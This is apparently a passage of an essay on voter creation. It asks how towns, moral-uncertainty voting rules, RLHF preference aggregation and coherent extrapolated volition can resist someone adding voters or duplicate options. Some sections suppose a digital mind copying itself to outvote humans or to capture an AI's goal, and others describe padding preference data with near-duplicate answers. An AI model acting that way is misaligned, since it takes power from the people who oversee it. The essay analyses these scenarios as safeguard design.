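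The same idea could apply to votes, but a share that sounds generous to humans can be far too small to protect a human majority. A fixed share protects humans as a bloc, and on most moral questions they don't vote as a bloc. Suppose the town gives its humans half of all voting power. The 39 of 99 humans who support the ban contribute 19.7 percent of the vote, the digital mind and its copies add their full 50 percent, and the ban passes with nearly 70 percent. Before the town adopted this safeguard, the digital mind had one vote in a hundred. The human share has to be at least 82.5 percent before the human majority is sure to win.

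The guarantee also doesn't stop digital minds from copying themselves. It protects humans from them, but if there were other digital minds in the town, each could increase its part of the digital share by multiplying, and those that declined to would end up with almost no power.

A more direct safeguard would require both a majority of humans and a majority of all voters. The ban would then fail, because only 39 of the 99 humans support it. But a human minority that wanted change would be in the same position as reformers under a supermajority rule, and digital minds could never change anything that most humans liked.

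The town could also entrench certain rights, such as human pensions and property, so that no vote could remove them. This does nothing about the hens, but it limits how much anyone can lose. It only works if somebody enforces it even when nearly all voters would prefer to repeal it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to keep the arrangement. They compare protecting humans in such a world to how societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

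But this is also voter creation, since humans would be making millions of voters and choosing their opinions in order to stay in power. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether engineering minds to consent is objectionable even if the outcome is fair, and suggest comparing it with shaping the preferences of human children. Parents do try to pass on their values, but guaranteeing that a child will vote to protect her mother's pension would go well beyond ordinary upbringing.

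### Excluding every AI system

The simplest rule denies the vote to all digital minds. It makes the number of copies irrelevant, but in the town it also takes away the original's vote.

Some American states have passed laws that would support such a rule. Idaho denied personhood to artificial intelligence in 2022, and North Dakota excluded it from the legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI, animals, plants, bodies of water or astronomical objects as legal persons. A bill that Ohio legislators introduced in 2025 would go further, declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors.

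These laws don't need to mention voting, because states already limit their elections to citizens. In practice, they close the usual route to political rights, in which a group first wins the right to own things and go to court, then asks for a say in government. An Ohio law that calls AI systems nonsentient would not change whether they can suffer. A court might also have to decide whether an emulated human brain counts as artificial intelligence or as a human being in another form.

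A digital mind that can't vote can still influence a vote. It could pay people to move to town, or persuade residents who can vote. Denying digital minds the vote therefore prevents them from deciding elections directly by copying themselves, but a digital mind could still use every older method of creating voters, and it may be much better at organising than Clive or Atchison.

Excluding a system from voting is clearly right if it has no interests and gravely wrong if it does, and people may find it hard to tell whether it does. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, customers want companions that act as though they have feelings, but companies also have a commercial incentive to train AI systems to deny being sentient and to say they like to serve. A system's statements about its own interests are therefore poor evidence of whether it has any.

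### What humans would accept if they could copy themselves

One way to choose between these rules is to ask, as Shulman and Bostrom do, whether humans with the same powers of reproduction would accept the restriction on themselves. They apply this test to minds that closely resemble human ones, and warn that other digital minds may differ in ways that call for different treatment.

Denying the vote to agents that can copy themselves fails this test. If humans learned to duplicate themselves, they might change how duplicates vote, but they would not disenfranchise everyone able to make one. Reduced rights for illegal copies also do badly. Many legal systems used to disadvantage children born outside marriage. In *Weber v. Aetna Casualty* (1972), the US Supreme Court rejected this as an unjust and ineffective way to deter the parents. Limits on reproduction seem likely to pass, at least if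 people could otherwise have a new baby every few minutes.

Requiring copies to share one vote seems reasonable just after duplication, but less so as their lives diverge. Suppose a woman named Alice duplicates herself at the age of 30. A week later, both Alices live in the same flat and have the same memories except for the last few days, so it seems reasonable for them to have one vote between them. By the age of 50, one is a baker and the other is a nurse in a different part of town. They have different families and disagree about politics. It would seem absurd to make them share a vote because of a duplication twenty years earlier. Identical twins also come from a single embryo, and nobody thinks they should have half a vote each.

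So the test favours a rule that changes over time, under which copies share a vote at first and later get a full vote each. This is fair to the two Alices, but it brings back the weakness of the waiting period. If the digital mind's 50 copies live separate lives for twenty years and still oppose battery cages, the ban passes 90–60. By then this may be the right result. The copies are established residents who have had plenty of time to change their minds, and it would be hard to explain to them why they should count for less than a human who moved to town last year.

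Combining this waiting period with a limit on making minds would prevent the worst cases, because an agent who may make only one copy cannot take over the town by waiting. This seems the best of the available packages, but it doesn't settle what to do if the digital mind illegally makes 50 copies and hides them until they have lived long enough to deserve a vote. The town must then either let it profit from the crime or deny votes to 50 people who have done nothing wrong.

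The test could be based on what someone would accept if they didn't know whether they were an original or a copy. This would correct for the bias of people who expect never to be copies. In the town after the copying, 50 of 150 residents are copies, so that person would have a one in three chance of being a copy and would give the copies' interests some weight. But if the digital mind had made 900 copies, the chance would be 90 percent, and they would want rules that suit copies. An agent could therefore change the result of this fairer test by making more copies.

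### Who votes on the rule

Suppose the town votes on whether to adopt vote sharing, with all 99 humans in favour and the digital mind against. If the town already counts ballots by vote sharing, the proposal wins 99–1, however many copies there are. If it uses one instance, one vote, the proposal wins 99–51 when the mind has made 50 copies, but loses 99–128 after seven doublings, when there are 128 instances. Each rule can therefore win a vote held under that same rule, so the boundary problem returns, and an agent can exploit it by copying itself early.

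The town should vote before anyone starts copying. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about their proposal to divide resources, which they find most attractive in advance, as a hedge against moral error and later conflict. They think the harder task is to stop one side from trampling the other once the balance of power has changed. An early vote does exclude the copies who will later live under the rule, but if the town waits to include them, their makers will have chosen how many there are. Kansas had the same problem with its first legislature, which could set the qualifications for every later election.

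A town could let its existing members decide case by case, rather than by a fixed rule, which new minds to admit, as many clubs and learned societies do with new members. Game theorists have studied what happens to such groups over time.

### Members who choose members

*Voting for Voters*, a 2001 paper by Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, examines a society that elects new members over a fixed number of rounds. Anyone supported by at least one member gets in, stays until the end, and can vote from the next round on. In the simplest version, every member regards everyone else as a friend or an enemy. Each round, a member gains 1 for every friend in the society and loses slightly more than 1 for every enemy.

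Suppose there are two rounds. Both founders like Ben and dislike Carl, but Ben likes Carl. If the founders admit Ben at once, each gains 2 from his company over the two rounds. But Ben will bring in Carl in round two, and each founder will lose a little over 1, for a net gain of a little under 1. If they wait until round two to admit Ben, he never gets to vote, and each founder gains exactly 1. So they delay admitting Ben because of how he would vote. Ben could promise not to support Carl in return for early admission, but once admitted he would have no reason to keep the promise.

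With more rounds, a founder may even want to admit an enemy. In an example with four rounds, the sole founder has five friends. Each of the five has a different friend of his own, his protégé. All the protégés like Dora, and Dora likes Emil. These are the only friendships, so the founder dislikes Dora, Emil and all the protégés.

If the founder admits just her five friends in round one, they bring in their protégés in round two. They can do this safely because the protégés won't admit Dora until the last round, for fear that she would bring in Emil. The founder gets 20 for her friends, minus about 15 for three rounds of five protégés and about 1 for Dora, which leaves 4. If the founder admits Emil along with her friends, the protégés no longer have a reason to keep Dora out. Her friends foresee that their protégés would bring in Dora immediately, so they keep the protégés out until round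 four. The founder then gets 20 for her friends, minus about 4 for Emil and 5 for the protégés, which leaves 11. Admitting her friends a round later without Emil would give her only 10.

Founders are cautious only because a friend's friends may be enemies. Barberà and colleagues also consider the case where friendship is *transitive*, meaning that a member's friends' friends are always that member's friends too. Admitting all their friends in round one is then an equilibrium for the founders, because no friend will bring in anyone the founders dislike.

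Copies that vote on a moral question are close to this case. The digital mind can sponsor 50 copies at once, and can do so on the first day if one member's support is enough for admission. It doesn't have to worry about whom the copies will sponsor, because they want exactly what it wants. Human organisers have never had such reliable allies, and in this model unreliable allies are a large part of what slows a faction's growth.

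The obvious precaution is to require more than one member's support to admit a new mind. If a majority of existing voters must approve, the 40 supporters of the ban can't admit any of the 50 copies. But the other 60 voters can keep admitting minds that agree with them until the minority can't win, so whichever side was ahead when copying began controls who gets to vote.

### Admission by majority, consensus or veto

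This kind of entrenchment depends partly on who applies. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) models each member's opinion as a point on a line from 0 to 1. At every step, two candidates appear with opinions drawn at random from the whole line, and each member votes for the closer one. Under majority rule, the candidate closer to the median member always joins. The random applicants gradually dilute the original majority, so whatever the founders thought, the group's median converges to 1/2 and its opinions settle into a triangular distribution around that point.

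In this model, requiring every member to agree on a newcomer makes the group less uniform. Suppose the members' opinions range from 0.1 to 0.9. If the candidates are at 0.3 and 0.6, the members disagree and nobody joins. If the candidates are at 0.02 and 0.04, everyone prefers the one at 0.04, who joins and becomes the new extreme. *Convergence of the Quantile Admission Process with Veto Power* (2018) explains that members agree only when both candidates are extremists in the same direction, and the milder of the two gets in. Over time, newcomers' opinions get closer and closer to the two ends of the scale. *How Many Freemasons Are There?* (2020) extends the rule to opinions on several issues at once. A candidate then joins only if every point in the region spanned by the members' opinions is closer to that candidate's opinions than to any rival's. As that region grows, fewer candidates can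 qualify.

A founder's veto can fail even more badly. Alon and colleagues place a founder at 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and let the group consider only whichever of two candidates is closer to her. That candidate joins if at least a share r of the members prefer him to the other. If r is above one half, the group eventually admits only people close to 0, at the opposite end from the founder.

The arithmetic behind this is surprisingly simple. Let r be 60 percent, and let q be the opinion that 40 percent of members lie below. The candidate closer to the founder gets in only if the midpoint between the two candidates is below q. If q is at or below the middle of the line, exactly half of the people admitted this way turn out to be below q. But only 40 percent of members are supposed to be below it, so q has to move down. The same thing then happens at the new position, and q keeps falling towards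 0. (If q starts above the middle, more than half of the newcomers are below it, and it falls as well.)

A human veto over new digital minds may not keep the electorate close to human opinion. The holder of a veto can reject the worse of two candidates, but can't influence which candidates appear or what the other members will accept.

In all these growing groups the candidates arrive at random, whereas a maker of digital minds can supply whatever opinions it likes. Alon and colleagues allow for this in groups of fixed size, where a newcomer has to replace a member whose term has ended. They assume that an adversary picks both the member and the challenger. For example, a committee might have four members with opinions at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on an endless line. The member at 0 comes up for re-election against a challenger at 3.9 and loses 2–1, because the members at 2 and 3 are closer to the challenger.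 The member at 1 then loses to a challenger at 4.9 in the same way. Challengers at 5.7 and 6.7 can then replace the two remaining founders. The whole committee is now further along the line than any founder was, and every change had majority support.

Under majority rule, an adversary can move a committee like this any distance. Alon and colleagues proved that requiring even one vote more than a majority limits how far it can move, and that the limit gets tighter as the requirement rises. If everyone has to agree, no newcomer can ever be further outside the founders' range than the width of that range. If a challenger needs more than three quarters of the votes, some committees contain a member whom nobody can replace. She sits between two clusters at opposite extremes, and neither cluster can ever drift far enough to reach her.

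A town that admitted new minds by vote could get this protection by requiring somewhat more than a majority. But the theorem covers only bodies of fixed size, and a digital mind has the advantage of being able to enlarge the electorate by copying itself.

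## Votes among moral views: splitting a theory, duplicating an option, fixing the membership

A resident who can't decide how to vote on battery cages can hold an imaginary election among moral theories. Each theory ranks the available acts, and its vote is weighted by her *credence* in it, meaning her degree of belief that it is true. William MacAskill proposed treating moral uncertainty this way in 2016, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) developed the idea at book length. The book recommends voting only when there is no way to compare how much is at stake according to different theories, and weighing the stakes directly when she can compare them.

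This election looks hard to game, but its result may depend on how the resident counts theories and acts. Theories aren't agents, so they can't move to town, open second accounts or misreport their rankings. If the resident pretends that a theory ranks acts differently from how it really does, MacAskill and colleagues remark, "she deceives only herself". But she may have a motive to count theories and acts in a particular way. Someone who likes cheap eggs, for example, can deceive herself, and an egg producer would have an interest in helping her do so.

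### Splitting a theory

Suppose Ruth has 40 percent credence in a view on which a hen's suffering matters as much as a human's, 35 percent in a view on which farmers may use animals as they please, and 25 percent in a view that condemns cruelty as a vice. The first and third views favour a ban on cages. The simplest way to decide is *My Favourite Theory*, which follows whichever theory has the most credence, so Ruth follows the first view and votes for the ban.

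Then she reads that the first view comes in two versions, which disagree about insects, and she gives each 20 percent. Her favourite theory is now the one about farmers, with 35 percent, so she votes to keep the cages. She has learned nothing about hens, and she is still 65 percent sure that the ban is right.

A credence-weighted vote between acts avoids this. Under *My Favourite Option*, Ruth chooses the act most likely to be permissible. The ban's probability of being permissible is 65 percent both before the split (40 + 25) and after it (20 + 20 + 25). The two versions divide one theory's weight, much as copies of a digital mind would under vote sharing.

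The protection depends on Ruth keeping the total at 40 percent when she splits it. People don't always keep such totals fixed. For example, investors whose provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds. If Ruth gives some credence to every theory on a list, whoever writes the list can give one side more weight by dividing its views into more theories.

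Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in 2014 with a rule for counting theories. Two versions count as the same theory if and only if the person is certain she will never face a situation in which they recommend different things. So Ruth may merge her two versions only if she is sure she will never face a choice about insects.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that under this rule, a real person has very little credence in any one theory. They imagine someone with 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 98 percent in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She isn't sure exactly how much more, so she has 1 percent credence in each of 98 versions, which differ in a few rare cases. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and she must follow it even when all 98 versions forbid what it recommends. That is a very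 bad result for a theory whose appeal was that people who follow it do what they think is probably right.

Gustafsson has since turned against the approach. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he argues that it can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person has any credence in. He finds the same problem in other methods that avoid comparing stakes, including My Favourite Option.

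This can happen with My Favourite Option. Suppose Ruth has one third credence in each of three theories and faces three proposals, one after another. Under each theory, a different proposal is worth 3 and the other two are worth −1 each. Two thirds of her credence is against each proposal, so she rejects all three, for a total of zero. Accepting all three would have been worth 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 according to every theory.

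### A parliament of theories

Members of a real parliament could solve Ruth's problem by trading votes. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) applies this idea to moral theories, developing a suggestion Nick Bostrom made in 2006. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the person's credence in it. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options and agree on compromises.

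Newberry and Ord favour *proportional-chance voting*, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose 60 delegates want to keep battery cages and 40 want to ban them at once. Each side values getting its way at 10 and losing at 0, and both would value phasing out the cages over ten years at 8. Under majority rule the 60 can win outright, so they have no reason to bargain. Under proportional-chance voting, the 60 have an expected value of 6 and the 40 have an expected value of 4, so both sides do better if they all vote for the phase-out.

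But a lottery may pick an option that hardly any delegates support. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, and then give the win to the option with the most votes. Real politicians would notice that no lottery takes place, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can simply assume that they believe in it.

In their main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that vertebrate welfare matters too, 10 percent that all animals count, including clams, and 20 percent that eating pork is always forbidden. Under My Favourite Theory she should choose the pork pie, and under My Favourite Option the linguine with clams. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. They can't derive this result exactly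 because it depends on how the delegates bargain.

Splitting a theory doesn't help it here, because 40 delegates have the same number of votes whether they sit as one party or two. Exaggerating the stakes doesn't win it more delegates either, which is an advantage over multiplying each theory's credence by the stakes it assigns. Newberry and Ord point out that under that method, a theory that equates killing any insect with killing a human could dominate someone's decisions even if she has very little credence in it.

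Credences add up to 100 percent, so the number of seats in this parliament is fixed and no one can create extra voters. The lottery itself would not protect a town from added voters. If residents held one on the cages, 21 newcomers would raise the ban's chance from 40 to 50.4 percent.

Telling the delegates that a lottery will decide also creates a problem that Newberry and Ord don't discuss. Suppose 60 of 100 delegates want to ban cages and don't care whether the ban starts on 1 January or 2 January. They have no reason to settle on one date, because 30 votes for each still gives a ban a 60 percent chance in the lottery they expect. But the option with the most votes wins, so the cages stay by 40 votes to 30 and 30, whereas with only one date on offer the ban would have won by 60 to 40. Newberry and Ord leave the choice of motions to common sense, which would probably combine these two dates,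 but many similar options are less obviously the same.

The parliament also has the problem of bad sequences. If it meets separately for each decision, delegates can't concede a minor matter today in return for winning an important one next month. Newberry and Ord note that settling every decision of a person's life in one sitting would remove the problem, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide.

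### Duplicating an option

For theories that rank acts without saying how much better one is than another, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the *Borda count*. Each theory gives an act one point for every act it ranks lower, and the points count in proportion to credence. Unlike My Favourite Option, this uses the whole ranking. In one of their cases, a judge must deal with an innocent man while a mob outside threatens to riot. Her credences are as follows:

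- 35 percent in a theory that ranks convicting him first, a retrial second and acquittal last
- 34 percent in one that ranks a retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last
- 31 percent in one that ranks acquittal first, a retrial second and conviction last

My Favourite Option selects conviction. The Borda count gives a retrial 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. The retrial wins because every theory ranks it first or second.

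The Borda count has a weakness, because an option can gain points from the presence of a worse version of itself. Suppose theories with 60 percent of Ruth's credence rank a ban above keeping the cages, and the rest rank the reverse. The ban wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Someone then adds a third option, keeping the cages and charging farmers a small, pointless fee. Every theory ranks this just below keeping the cages without the fee.

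| Option | Points from theories with 60% credence | Points from theories with 40% credence | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the cages | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Keep the cages | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Keep the cages, with a pointless fee | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Keeping the cages now wins, although nobody's ranking of the original two options has changed. Overturning a 60–40 vote in the town took 21 newcomers, but here it takes one silly option. In general, if a ban has credence p, adding k options of this kind defeats it when

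k + 1 > p/(1 − p).

Even if Ruth is 99 percent sure that a ban is better, 99 pointless variations are enough, and they cost nothing to write down.

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced a property that rules out this kind of manipulation, called *independence of clones*. Options are *clones* if no voter ranks any other option between them or level with any of them. A voting rule has the property if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or which other option wins if none of them does. The two ways of keeping the cages are clones, so the Borda count lacks this property.

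### Giving options a size

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with a runaway train that will kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flip a switch so that the train kills one person instead, or push a large man into its path. Given her credences, the Borda count ranks flipping the switch highest. If she can flip the switch either left or right, with the same effect, the Borda count ranks doing nothing highest.

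They fix this by giving each option a *measure*, its share of the space of possibilities, with all shares adding up to 1. A theory's score for an option is the total measure of the options ranked below it minus the total measure of those ranked above it. When Sophie distinguishes two ways to flip the switch, the two ways split the measure of flipping it. The scores below are in percentage points. The first two columns use the number of options below minus the number above, which gives the same ranking as ordinary Borda points when there are no ties.

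| Option | One way to flip the switch | Two ways, without a measure | Two ways, with a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 60 | 13.3 |
| Flip the switch | 50 | 50 each | 16.7 each |
| Push the man | −90 | −160 | −30 |

This works because every theory regards left and right as exactly equal. It does not fully solve the problem of the pointless fee, because every theory ranks the version with the fee slightly lower. If a ban gets half of the measure and each way of keeping the cages gets a quarter, the ban scores 0.10 and keeping the cages without a fee scores 0.15, so the duplicate still reverses the result.

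The repair limits the damage. If the worse duplicates have a total measure of a, the ban scores 0.1 and the best way of keeping the cages scores a − 0.1, so the cages stay only if a is more than 0.2. a must also be less than a half, because all the ways of keeping the cages have a total measure of a half. By the same reasoning, a ban with at least 75 percent credence would be safe from any number of worse duplicates.

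Ruth could also delete any option that every theory ranks below some other option. That would remove the duplicate with the pointless fee, but an organiser could instead give the duplicate a feature that counts in its favour under one obscure theory. The duplicate would then survive and take nearly as many points from the ban as before.

A measure stops people from winning by dividing options, but whoever sets it may be able to choose the winner. In Sophie's case, I assumed that each of the three options has a third of the measure, and the answer depends on that choice. If pushing the man has less than two sevenths, doing nothing beats flipping the switch.

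### Comparing options two at a time

Rules that compare options in pairs handle the pointless fee better. A ban beats each way of keeping the cages by 60 to 40, so it wins however many variations someone adds. A *Condorcet rule* always chooses the option that beats every other one head-to-head, if there is one. If there isn't, the rule needs another way to decide, such as picking the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest.

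MacAskill and colleagues reject Condorcet rules because more support for a theory can produce a result that is worse according to that theory. Their example involves a military commander with four plans, but the numbers work equally well for 16 people:

| Number of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | D, A, C, B |
| 4 | B, C, D, A |
| 1 | C, D, B, A |

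D wins because its worst defeat, by 10 votes to 6, is smaller than any other option's worst defeat. D is the second choice of the person in the last row. Suppose she makes four copies of herself, who vote as she does. D now loses to C by 14 to 6, while B's worst defeat is only 11 to 9. So B, her third choice, wins instead of D.

A rule under which copying voters can backfire gives only limited protection against voter creation, because copying backfires only for some patterns of votes. An honest voter can also get a worse result by turning up. When a person uses such a rule to weigh moral theories, new evidence for a theory can lead her to do something worse by that theory's standards. This never happens under the Borda count. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, nevertheless proposes a Condorcet-type rule, which he argues has several advantages over Borda and mostly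 avoids the objection. Protection against duplicate options seems worth some disadvantages elsewhere, since anyone can invent an option, while changing someone's credences usually takes an argument.

### Duplicate answers in preference data

Developers of language models face a version of this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people repeatedly choose the better of two answers, and an algorithm turns their choices into a *reward function* that scores answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) treats the people as voters and the answers as options. The standard algorithm ranks answers in order of their average win rate against the others, so it is closely related to the Borda count.

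Suppose people prefer answer X to Y 60 percent of the time, X to Z 55 percent of the time, and Y to Z 70 percent of the time. X wins 57.5 percent of its comparisons on average and Y wins 55 percent. Adding a reworded copy of Z makes each comparison with Z count twice, so X's average falls to 56.7 percent and Y's rises to 60 percent. Y moves ahead although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

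Duplicates like this can appear without anyone cheating. Crowdworkers choose their own topics, and a language model that writes the answers may produce many that are nearly the same. Procaccia and colleagues adapt independence of clones to this setting by requiring that adding a near-duplicate barely change the reward function. They show that the standard algorithm fails this test and prove that a modified version that gives less weight to answers resembling others passes it. In the example, giving Z and its copy half weight each restores the original averages.

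They also tested both algorithms on answers to a single prompt, using language models in place of human judges. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard algorithm's output significantly more than the weighted algorithm's. This result supports the proof, but the test was small and used simulated voters.

The method assumes that people value similar answers similarly, and it needs a way to measure similarity, such as the distance between numerical representations of the answers' text. Someone could therefore add weight to an answer by rewording it until the two versions no longer measured as similar, just as a digital mind could give its copies new tastes in music to pass a test of divergence.

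### Whose wishes to extrapolate

A person who weighs moral theories by credence does not need to decide how many voters there are, because the credences add up to 100 percent. A proposal to combine people's wishes has no such fixed total, so someone has to decide whose wishes to include.

*Coherent extrapolated volition*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first proposed in 2004, is a goal meant for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are very confident that they can give it a complicated goal. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky writes that the AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had more self-control. It would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people's wishes agreed. For example, nearly everyone would presumably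 still want the AI not to kill them.

This differs from a majority vote in several ways. The AI consults the opinions people would have after extrapolation, so the town's 60–40 split on battery cages might vanish once everyone understood what life is like for a caged hen. If the split remained, the AI would not simply side with the majority. In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky added that the strength of a wish matters as well as how many people hold it, so a clear, strong wish of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60 percent. He also wanted blocking an action to be easier than bringing one about.

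But *Time to think about ASI constitutions* calls the proposal notably ambiguous about how to get from the opinions of many people to a single "we". The method chosen affects how easily someone could game the process by adding members. Suppose copies of human minds counted as members, and the AI acted only on wishes that more than 90 percent of members shared. If all 8.2 billion living humans wanted something, a single opponent could block it with about 911 million copies, which takes 30 rounds of doubling. To force through something that every human opposed, the opponent would need about 74 billion copies, or 37 rounds. Extrapolation wouldn't prevent this, because copies that start out identical would presumably reach the same conclusions after the same reflection.

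Yudkowsky gives several reasons for starting with living humans. He argues that if including animals is right, well-informed humans would want to include them, and the AI would do so. Including them from the start would make the decision permanent even if it was a mistake. Extrapolated animals might also want things that nobody who cares about their welfare would welcome.

Yudkowsky recognises that these reasons justify too much, since programmers could also use them to defend extrapolating only themselves. He therefore relies on fairness and on avoiding a fight over who controls the future. "Everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that people can agree on without negotiating, and it covers everyone who could object to being left out. It also covers young children and people who have never heard of AI, who will live in the world that results.

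*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* considers narrower memberships, including a single human whose extrapolated wishes would affect everyone. A smaller group might agree more easily, but whoever selected it would have great influence over the outcome. The essay also mentions Yudkowsky's suggestion of a "last judge" who could stop the AI from carrying out the result if something had gone horribly wrong. A judge with only that power could not add the wishes of people who had been left out.

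A rule that counts "currently existing" members must specify a date. If the date is the day the AI starts, anyone who knows it in advance can create members the week before. A date in the past would prevent that. Keeping people on the list if they die before the AI starts would also remove a reason to kill them. But a cut-off one year before the start would leave out roughly 130 million people who were alive when the AI began to act, since about that many children are born each year.

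The list would also need a rule for digital minds that existed before the date. Excluding them all would leave out minds that nobody made to influence the result, but including every copy would reward anyone who had made copies early. Extrapolating every sentient being would raise a similar problem with animals. There are more than 20 billion chickens, so they would outnumber humans if each individual counted equally, and a hatchery could produce new members by the million. It is also unclear whether a hen that knew everything an AI knew would still be a hen, and what it would want.

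Under Yudkowsky's proposal, outsiders can still benefit if the members would want them to. That may be enough for children born after the cut-off, since most people care about the next generation, though these children would live with the result for longer than almost anyone whose wishes had shaped it. Hens and digital minds would have a much weaker guarantee, because their treatment would depend on how far human sympathy grew under reflection.
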